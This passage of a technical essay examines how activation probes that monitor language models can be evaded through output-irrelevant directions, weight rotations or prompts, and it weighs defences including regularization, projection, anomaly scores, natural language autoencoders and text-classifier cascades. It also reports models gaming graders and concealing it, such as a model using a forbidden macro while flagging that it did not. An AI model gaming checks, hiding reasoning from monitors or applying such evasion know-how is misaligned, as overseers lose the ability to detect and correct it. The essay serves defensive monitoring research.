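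In four of the cases, a narrow measure of the output overstated how much the activations could change without affecting it. A broader measure also picked up effects through the normalization (GPT-2), attention (Llama 2), other token positions (damped changes) or later questions (swapped concepts). The MLP's null space is the exception, because the algebraic result holds for every later token. Nobody has made the broader comparison for the birth-year probe.

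### The trade-off at the last layer

Let x be the last layer's vector after the final normalization, W_U the unembedding, and z = W_U x the logits. Suppose a probe's weight vector w lies in the row space of W_U. It is then a combination of the matrix's rows, w = W_Uᵀ c, where c holds one coefficient per vocabulary token. Leaving out the constant b, the score is

w · x = c · (W_U x) = c · z

Nobody can change this score without changing the logits, but the score can also be calculated from the logits without the probe. In the three-coordinate example, the probe with weights (1, 1, 0) adds the two logits. The probe with weights (0.5, 0, 1) also depends on the third coordinate, which can't be calculated from the logits and which an adversary can change without affecting them.

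The same reasoning applies to any probe and any definition of the output. If two activations lead to the same output but different probe scores, the probe detects a difference that the output does not show. Someone who can replace one activation with the other can then change the score without changing the output. If no such pair exists, the score is a function of the output and adds no information to it.

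A probe that reads quiet directions can let an adversary hide something from it without adding any information. It adds information only if naturally occurring activations differ along those directions, but it leaves room for hiding if an adversary can produce any activation that does. The weight that an unregularized probe puts on quiet directions by chance helps only the adversary.

In Emneby and colleagues' toy transformer, the unregularized probe did become more accurate, but 91.5% of its squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Swapping values along this direction barely changed the output. The standard deviation along this direction is about a billionth, far below the rounding errors of the 16-bit formats in which large models usually run, so any accuracy gain that depended on it would probably disappear in practice.

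GPT-2's unembedding has no exact null space, so the output of every linear probe on the normalized final vector can in principle be computed from the logits. But for a direction with singular value 0.01, recovering the activation's coordinate requires dividing a combination of logits by 0.01, which turns an error of 0.01 in that combination into an error of 1 in the coordinate. A smaller singular value therefore lets an adversary move the activation further before the logits noticeably change, and also makes the coordinate harder to recover from the logits.

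A monitor that reads only the text gets far less information than one that has the logits. Choosing one token out of 50,257 conveys at most about 16 bits, whereas the logits also show how close the other tokens came to being chosen. A probe confined to the row space can use this extra information, so it can provide a lot that is missing from the text, but nothing beyond what is in the logits.

A probe can still be useful when its score is a function of the output. It may take less compute than a second model that infers the same thing from the text. A probe in a middle layer may also detect information before the model writes it. If the model will later express that information in its answer, changing it would change the text, so the probe can give an early warning without leaving much room for hiding.

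Whether a direction affects the output also depends on the token's position. At most positions in a prompt, the next token is already given, so the program discards the logits. No attention head reads the last layer's output vector either. A last-layer probe at these positions therefore reads a vector in which no direction affects the reply.

The probe of David and colleagues seems to be an example. They describe it as reading the final residual stream at the end of the user's message. Llama's chat format inserts a fixed header between that point and the reply, so the vector such a probe reads does not affect the reply. To exploit this, an adversary would have to edit that vector directly, because changing the prompt also changes the earlier layers, which do affect the reply.

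### Earlier layers: a first-order approximation

In earlier layers, no single matrix links the activation to the logits, but for small changes the Jacobian can take the place of the unembedding. If f(x) gives the logits for an activation x, then for a small change δ

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J δ

where J holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every coordinate of x. If w is a combination of the rows of J, so that w = Jᵀ c, the probe's score changes by

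w · δ = c · (J δ)

To first order, the change in the logits then determines the change in the score. A change in the null space of J has no first-order effect on the logits, and it affects the score only if w has a component in that null space.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) applies this to steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behavior. If J has a null space, adding any vector in that space to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same first-order effect. But J, like the unembedding, has more rows than columns, so its shape does not guarantee a null space.

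Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86 to 94% of the dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B have no effect on the output. They base this on how little activations vary along most directions across 200 prompts, not on J. With one activation per prompt, the activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would count as null regardless of what later layers do with them. (The percentages also don't match the numbers of active directions in the same table, which would give 93 to 99%.) Activations also hardly vary along a dormant direction, yet a push along it can change the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown that their estimated null space is the null space of J.

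Their measurements show that the logits do change. Adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length to a steering vector moved the logits 54 to 105% as far as the steering vector itself did. This was 27 to 53% less than replacing the steering vector with a random one moved them. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding one does, and this alone would account for a difference of about 29%.

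Classifiers' ratings of the generated text for traits such as formality and politeness did stay nearly constant. The average differences were small in most tests but larger in some. Similar ratings are a much looser standard than identical text, because two quite different replies can be equally polite.

Even where J has a null space, a direction in it may still change the output. J depends on the activation and on the rest of the prompt, so a direction that has no first-order effect for one prompt may have one for another. J also covers only the logits at one position. To keep the whole text the same, a change must have no effect on later positions either. Each later position adds rows to J, and a direction stays in the null space only if the new rows also map it to zero, so the null space can shrink as the reply gets longer.

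Larger changes cause a different problem. If the first-order approximation held, the size of the response would depend only on the length of Jδ, whose square is

|J δ|² = δᵀ (JᵀJ) δ

This approximation implies an exponent of exactly 2 in the experiments of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (with J mapping to the late-layer vector they measured). Random directions gave almost exactly 2, but meaningful directions such as wealth or gender gave about 2.4. The approximation therefore fails along the kind of direction that a probe is likely to use.

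On an activation plateau, J also overstates how much an activation can change without affecting the output. Small changes in nearly every direction have little effect, but the output responds more once the activation reaches the plateau's edge. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations in layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B by 30 degrees toward poverty, the model continued "The other day I met someone who" with a story about someone too poor to buy food.

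*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) found a similar edge between answering and refusing, with the activations of normal answers and of refusals in separate regions, or basins. Pushing just the first activation of a reply to a harmless question into the refusal basin made the model refuse, and the activations of the following tokens stayed in that basin. Derivatives at the starting point would not have revealed the boundary or what lies beyond it.

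### Someone who sets activations directly

Someone who can edit activations while the model runs can change them along any direction at any layer, but in the residual stream they would have to experiment to find which changes leave the output the same.

None of the six cases tests whether an edit can remove a safety classifier's flag and leave an entire reply unchanged. The closest measurement is the birth-year swap, which covered one regression probe and one position.

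This kind of access normally belongs to whoever runs the model, including anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. These operators have little reason to hide anything from their own monitor, since they could switch it off. They have more reason if someone else, such as an outside auditor, relies on activations they supply.

### Someone who changes the weights

An adversary who can change the weights may not need output-irrelevant directions. Suppose a layer has two hidden values, 2 and 5, and the next layer multiplies them by 1 and 3 and adds the results, which gives 17. If the adversary swaps the two units, along with all their weights, the values become 5 and 2, the multipliers 3 and 1, and the result is still 17. But a probe that reads the first unit now gets 5 instead of 2.

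Venkatesh and Kurapath give the general version for a simple network. If an invertible matrix A transforms the activations h of one layer, and the next layer's weights W compensate for it, then

(W A⁻¹)(A h) = W h

Every later activation and output stays the same for every input, so no test of the model's behavior could detect the change. But a fixed probe now computes w · (A h) instead of w · h, which can be a different number. The information is still there, since a linear probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀ w would give the original scores.

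A transformer's architecture limits the choice of A. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden value separately, so A can reorder the hidden units but in general can't mix them. All later layers read the residual stream, so transforming it requires adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. The transformation also has to be compatible with the normalization. RMSNorm divides by a quantity proportional to the vector's length, which rotation doesn't change, so one can rotate the whole stream after merging the normalization's learned weights into the matrices that follow it.

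This argument is mathematical, and Venkatesh and Kurapath did not test it on probes. In the study of training against probes mentioned earlier, researchers found that models learned to evade a fixed probe while keeping the unwanted behavior. But this training changes the output as well as the activations, so the result does not show that the models used a transformation like this one.

### Someone who only supplies text

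Most users can only write prompts. A prompt determines all the activations together, so a user can't set one component separately from the rest.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a related limit. After a steering vector is added to a model's activations, almost surely no prompt could produce exactly the same activations without steering.

The proof relies on two facts. First, there are only countably many prompts, so the activations they produce form at most a countable set in a continuous space. Second, the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from some other prompt is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. Mishra and colleagues show that it isn't zero everywhere,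 so the probability of an exact match is zero for randomly initialized weights. Earlier work lets them extend this result to trained models.

They cover random steering vectors and vectors computed as the difference between two average activations. Someone could still choose a vector to produce a match at one position, but the activations would then almost surely differ at the next position.

In experiments on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, an algorithm tried every vocabulary token at the first position, kept the one whose activation matched the target, and moved on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from normal activations but failed at the first token every time when the activations were steered. The nearest token was usually still the original one, so steering had moved the activations away from the original prompt without bringing them closer to another.

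The theorem assumes infinitely precise numbers, and Mishra and colleagues leave the effects of limited precision open. In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, while one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 carries about 17 bits. There are therefore more 3,900-token prompts than possible vectors, so some of these prompts must share the same activation at a given layer and position. This doesn't mean that any of these prompts produces a particular steered activation.

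More importantly, a prompt does not have to match a steered activation exactly to evade a probe. Any activation that scores below the threshold is enough, and these fill one side of a plane. Mishra and colleagues also leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered activation. Their theorem shows that evading a probe by editing activations is not evidence that a prompt could evade it, but it doesn't show that prompts can't evade probes.

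Some evidence suggests that text alone can change a probe's reading while the reply stays much the same. David and colleagues found that ordinary typing mistakes made a linear probe miss more malicious prompts, although such mistakes usually leave the meaning of the reply intact. The copying experiments with the Jacobian lens are another example, but their prompts openly contained the differing instructions.

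### The model itself

A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, including what it has already written. The model cannot set them directly, so it can shift them along a direction that does not affect the output only if its weights already produce that shift in response to some text.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to hide something from a probe using directions that do not affect the output. Moving along a direction that affects no prediction does not change the training loss, so the content of such directions is mostly a by-product of other computations. But if developers include a probe's score in the training objective, lowering that score reduces the loss even when the text stays the same. Ordinary training also does shape what the model stores in directions that affect only later tokens.

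The available measurements test whether a model can change its activations when prompted to, which is broader than changing them only along directions that do not affect the output. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) tested 25 open-weight models and found that this ability did not track parameter count and that newer models often scored lower than older ones from the same family.

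### What successful evasion does and does not prove

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversaries defeated probes by optimizing against them, but that evading the monitors made the model worse at a complex programming task.

Such a success does not by itself show that the adversary used output-irrelevant directions. An adversary who wants a harmful answer usually doesn't need one particular wording. The attack may therefore lower the probe's score entirely by changing activations along directions that do affect the output, so that the model writes a different but equally harmful answer. The probe may also be inaccurate on inputs unlike its training data.

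To tell these explanations apart, one would have to measure how much of the fall in the score came through output-irrelevant directions, and compare the text with what the model would otherwise have written. Bailey and colleagues report a loss of performance on the programming task, which suggests that, at least on that task, some of the changes were in directions that affect the output. The model would have written the same code as before if all the changes had been in output-irrelevant directions.

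## What defenders can do about directions the output does not constrain

A defender can make a probe depend less on directions that do not affect the output, or add a second check that cannot be misled by changes along those directions. The first approach gives up some of the information that makes probes useful. The second takes more computation, and if the check reads only text, it misses anything the text does not show.

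### Choosing the penalty with intervention tests

The remedy that takes the least extra work is to fit the same kind of probe with a suitable penalty on large weights, which made the birth-year probe far less sensitive to small moves. The size of the penalty, λ, is hard to choose. Choosing it by accuracy on new examples can select the wrong probe, as it did in the toy transformer. Emneby and colleagues instead chose the λ for which the model's answer best followed swaps along the probe's direction. This test requires extra runs of the model during development but no extra computation once the probe is in use.

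A probe for harmful requests has no obvious counterpart in the output, unlike a birth-year probe, whose counterpart is the decade. A developer could test whether the model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request when its activation's component along the probe's direction is replaced with the one from a harmless request. But this test would favor probes that detect whether the model is about to refuse, and such a probe could miss a harmful request that the model is about to answer, which is the most important case for monitoring.

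Developers may also be using weaker penalties than they intend. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* lists a weight decay of 0.003, a learning rate of 0.0001 and 1,000 training steps. If the optimizer multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate at each step, as common implementations do, the decay shrinks a weight by only about 0.03% over the whole training run. It therefore does little to prevent Google's probes from relying on quiet directions. This doesn't show that they do rely on them, because training for so few steps at a low learning rate also keeps the weights from growing.

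Developers can train probes on the residual stream instead of an MLP's hidden units. This takes no extra compute and avoids a null space that makes up three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions in GPT-2 Small. Google's probes read the residual stream halfway through the model. In a model with LayerNorm, a developer can also subtract the average of the activation's entries before applying the probe. This removes the one direction that has exactly no effect on the output at any layer, but it leaves directions along which small changes have no noticeable effect and larger ones do.

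### Discarding components that later layers do not use

A stricter remedy is to remove the output-irrelevant part of the activation before the probe reads it. If P is the projection onto the directions that later layers use, the score becomes

w · (P x) = w_R · x

where w_R is the part of the weight vector outside the output-irrelevant directions. A change inside those directions then has no effect on the score, whatever its size.

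In the three-coordinate example, removing the third coordinate lowers the score from 4 to 1, below the threshold of 2, so the developer has to refit the probe. If harmful and harmless texts also differ in the first two coordinates, a new probe can use that difference. If they differ only in the third, no probe on the projected activation can tell them apart, whatever its weights. Removing a coordinate leaves less room to hide something from the probe, but it can also remove information the probe needs.

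In the hidden layer of an MLP, the projection that discards the null space is easy to compute from the second matrix, W_out. But when W_out has full rank, the part that remains and the MLP's output determine each other exactly, so a probe gets the same information from either one. In GPT-2's name-completion task, the projection would remove most of the trace of the name order from what the probe reads at that layer, though the residual stream still contains it.

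A developer has to find out by experiment which residual stream directions the later layers use, and the result depends on what each direction is compared with. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that random directions may lie close to the null space of the later computation, so even a direction with little influence can look important next to them. They therefore used differences between activations at two random positions in chat data as a baseline, because these are more likely to lie in directions the model uses. These differences had a larger effect than random vectors, though still close to zero in most cases.

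A possible shortcut for telling used directions from unused ones is to look at the weights that connect them to later layers. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that these weights predict which features will change a model's behavior when researchers steer with them. A similar calculation might help defenders find the directions that later layers don't use.

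A low influence on average is not enough to justify discarding a direction. The weakest output directions of Qwen3-8B hardly affect the average loss, but the model needs them to copy from earlier text. A concept in the activations may also affect nothing until a user asks about it. A less drastic option is to keep all directions and add a separate penalty on the probe's weight in the suspect ones:

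error + λ |w|² + μ |w_N|²

With μ = 0, this is ordinary ridge regression, and as μ grows, it approaches full removal. The developer can then measure how much accuracy the probe loses with each reduction in w_N. The argument for both versions is algebraic, and developers would have to measure how much accuracy a real safety probe loses under each.

### Watching the unused part for unusual values

Instead of discarding the output-irrelevant part, a defender could keep it and raise an alarm when it takes unusual values. This requires the average μ_N and covariance matrix Σ of that part on normal traffic. The squared distance of a new activation x_N from the average is

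D² = (x_N − μ_N)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x_N − μ_N)

which counts a given movement more heavily along directions that normally vary little. A probe with large weights on quiet directions is especially easy to mislead by a short move along them, and those are the moves that raise D² most.

How well this can work depends on how much the output-irrelevant part normally contributes to the probe's score. Let σ_N be the standard deviation of that contribution, w_N · x_N, on normal traffic. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change inside the output-irrelevant directions that lowers the score by Δ must have a length of at least

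Δ / σ_N

measured on the same scale as D. Suppose there are 100 such directions and the score has to fall by 2. If the activations follow a normal distribution, D² is typically about 100, give or take 14. With σ_N = 0.1, the change has a length of at least 20 and raises D² by roughly 400, which is easy to notice. With σ_N = 2, a length of 1 is enough, and the rise in D² disappears in the ordinary variation.

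Monitoring the output-irrelevant part of an activation works best when that part normally contributes little to the probe's score, but then discarding it would also lose little. When it contributes a lot, it may hold information worth keeping, but an adversary can change it by ordinary amounts without triggering the alarm.

Computing D² takes little more than a matrix multiplication, so the main problem is false alarms. Text could look suspicious because its language or document type was missing from the sample of normal traffic. In directions where activations vary less than the rounding errors of 16-bit formats, Σ⁻¹ would amplify those errors, so the defender would have to set a minimum variance. Attention sinks have extreme values in normal use, so they would need their own averages.

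### Describing the whole activation in words

The Jacobian lens reads an activation through its average effect on the output, so it can miss directions that have no such effect. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do not have this restriction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training minimizes

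average of |h − AR(z)|²

where h is the original activation, z the description, and AR(z) the reconstruction. The error counts all directions of h alike, whether or not later layers use them.

Both copies start with supervised training on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, after which the reconstructions typically explain 30 to 40% of the activations' variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction, while the second learns to reconstruct the activations from them. In the NLAs for three Claude models, this raised the share of variance explained to 60 to 80%.

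The remaining 20 to 40% of the variance limits what an NLA can reveal. The squared error used in training also gives little weight to low-variance directions. Perfectly describing a direction that holds 0.01% of the variance raises the explained share by only 0.01 percentage points, so training does little to make an NLA describe the kind of direction that an unregularized probe overweights. Every activation is also scaled to length one, which removes anything encoded only in the length.

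NLAs can nevertheless reveal content that the text does not show. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 represented a conversation as a test without saying so. For each conversation, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's replies and counted the conversation if at least one mentioned being tested. The share of conversations counted exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. Of 50 real coding conversations, the method counted two, both about designing evaluations. Adding a steering vector for being tested raised the share, and subtracting the vector lowered it. These shares allow comparisons between conditions, but a share of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

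In another experiment, an automated investigator had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The model's developers had trained it to exploit supposed biases of the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. With an NLA, the investigator could find the cause even without access to the training data. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned these biases as a known phenomenon. An NLA for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases, but did not mention them as a known phenomenon. Whether defenders find something can therefore depend on which layer they choose.

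The descriptions also contain false statements. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records included a source that the passage never mentions. Broad statements about the topic were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more often true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text, because there is no independent record of what a model represents internally. They also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor.

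NLAs require too much compute to run on more than selected passages. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every position of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens. A linear probe needs only one dot product per token. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B with reinforcement learning also took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. A defender could use NLAs to investigate cases that another monitor has flagged, but would then not run them on cases that no monitor flags.

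### Comparing a model with its original

Activation differencing is aimed at someone who has changed a model's weights. Minder and colleagues give the same text to the original model and the finetuned one, and subtract the activations:

δ = h_finetuned − h_original

They average this difference over 10,000 ordinary web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens, at the middle layer. To interpret the average, they insert it into a prompt that makes the model name related tokens. They also add it to the finetuned model's activations while the model writes, which makes the text resemble the finetuning data. For instance, a model finetuned on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke by promising high returns.

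The tests covered 33 finetuned models, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained on false facts, some on bad advice, and some to play a word-guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. GPT-5 had to identify the purpose of the finetuning without seeing the training data. A second model graded its answer from 1 to 5, and a grade of 2 required roughly the right topic or objective.

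| What GPT-5 could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Questions only, up to 50 | 39% | 1% |

The differences came from web text unrelated to the finetuning, so a defender would not need to guess which prompts trigger the new behavior. In a smaller test, comparing the finetuned model with the version before chat training worked about as well, even though that difference also includes the effects of chat training.

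Such clear traces seem to come from narrow training data. If every example is about baking, adding a constant "baking" component to the activations lowers the loss on all of them. Replacing the component along δ with the original model's made the finetuned models worse on their training data, but improved predictions on ordinary web text in two of three models. Broad chat training left few or no readable traces. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten finetuning examples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5 no longer averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. In some models, the mixing also weakened what the finetuning was supposed to teach. A lack of readable traces is therefore not evidence that the weights are unchanged.

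An adversary can also rotate the whole residual stream without changing the output, as described earlier. If A is the rotation, each activation h changes by (A − I)h, which can be large even though it has no meaning in terms of training data. The size of this difference would reveal the change, but a list of tokens related to it might not. If the adversary only reorders the hidden units of an MLP, the residual stream doesn't change at all, so the comparison has to include the layer that the probe reads.

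A defender who holds the original weights can detect any change by comparing the files, which is simpler than activation differencing. Activation differencing is useful when the defender already knows that someone has finetuned the model and wants to find out for what purpose. In either case, the defender should retest an existing probe on the altered model before relying on it.

### How Google's probes combine tokens

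Google's probes for Gemini show how a production monitor deals with ordinary changes in its input. They are designed to detect a short harmful request even in a text of almost a million tokens. In such a long text, a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens loses the signal. If 20 tokens score 5 and 900,000 others score −1, the average is −0.9999.

The probe that the researchers selected passes each token's activation through a small network with two layers of 100 units. Ten attention heads then assign each token j a value v_j and a weight α_j. For every window of ten tokens, the probe computes a weighted average,

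Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j

and it keeps the highest one. In the example above, the harmful tokens fill at least one window, so the result is 5 regardless of how long the rest of the text is. Someone who wants to lower such a score has to change every window above the threshold, while lowering an average can take a large change at only a few tokens.

The researchers trained this probe only on short texts and tested it on cyberattack requests in other forms. The table compares the probe with two older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text.

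| Test | Linear probe, average | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, short: flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless, long: flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions: flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks, short: missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks, long: missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
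| Attacks over several turns: missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks: missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by a model: missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The new design nearly solves the problem of long texts without the 22-fold rise in training cost that the researchers measured when they trained on long texts directly. However, taking a maximum can flag harmless texts, because a long text has many chances to produce a high score. One variant that took the maximum over single tokens flagged 82% of long harmless texts.

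In all these tests the text changed as well as the activations, so the results do not measure how easily someone could move an activation without affecting the output. They also show that a probe can miss most attacks even when nobody uses directions that do not affect the output. The linear probe missed 99% of the long attacks because it averaged over too many tokens.

### Adding a classifier that reads only text

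The table also shows that the probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks, while the text classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed fewer of the disguised attacks. Using both can improve accuracy for that reason alone.

A text classifier is also unaffected by changes to the monitored model's activations along output-irrelevant directions, because its verdict depends only on the text (apart from its own randomness). Suppose a probe catches 90% of harmful conversations, a text classifier catches 80%, and a flag from either one is enough. Together they catch at least 90%, or 98% if their misses are independent. If an adversary disables the probe completely without changing the text, the text classifier still catches 80%.

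This holds only if the text classifier checks every conversation. In the combination that Google tested, the text classifier runs only when the probe is uncertain. With a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂, the system does the following:

- If the score is at most τ₁, it passes the prompt without calling the classifier.
- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, it follows the classifier's verdict.
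- If the score is at least τ₂, it flags the prompt.

An adversary who pushes the score below τ₁ therefore gets past both, because none of the altered conversations reach the text classifier, and the 80% becomes zero. This arrangement saves the most computation, but it also depends most on the probe. The Anthropic system described earlier has the same weakness, since a linear probe screens all traffic first.

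A compromise is to send a random sample of the low-scoring conversations to the text classifier too. With a 5% sample, the classifier would catch 4% of the altered conversations (5% of 80%). That is little protection against a single attempt, but someone who made 50 attempts would have an 87% chance of being caught at least once, if the catches are independent. Checking every conversation also protects against the first attempt, but it requires running a second model on all traffic and adds false alarms. If a flag from either the selected probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash were enough to flag a prompt, the system would flag up to 1% of short harmless prompts at the rates in the table.

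The defender can also run the same text through a trusted copy of the model and apply the probe to the copy's activations. Changes to the original model's activations or weights would then affect the result only if they also changed the text. This requires another pass through the model, and the probe would miss anything that only the altered model represents.

Someone who can only write prompts can still change the scores of both the probe and the text classifier, because a new prompt is a new text. A disguise that lowers the probe's score may also lower the text classifier's.

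A text classifier also can't detect harm that the text does not reveal. In a training run of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to indicate that it hadn't. A text classifier could find the macro in the code, but the NLA descriptions also pointed to an intention to mislead the grader, which the model never wrote down. If only a probe detects such an intention, disabling the probe leaves the intention undetected.

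Text may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. But *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.
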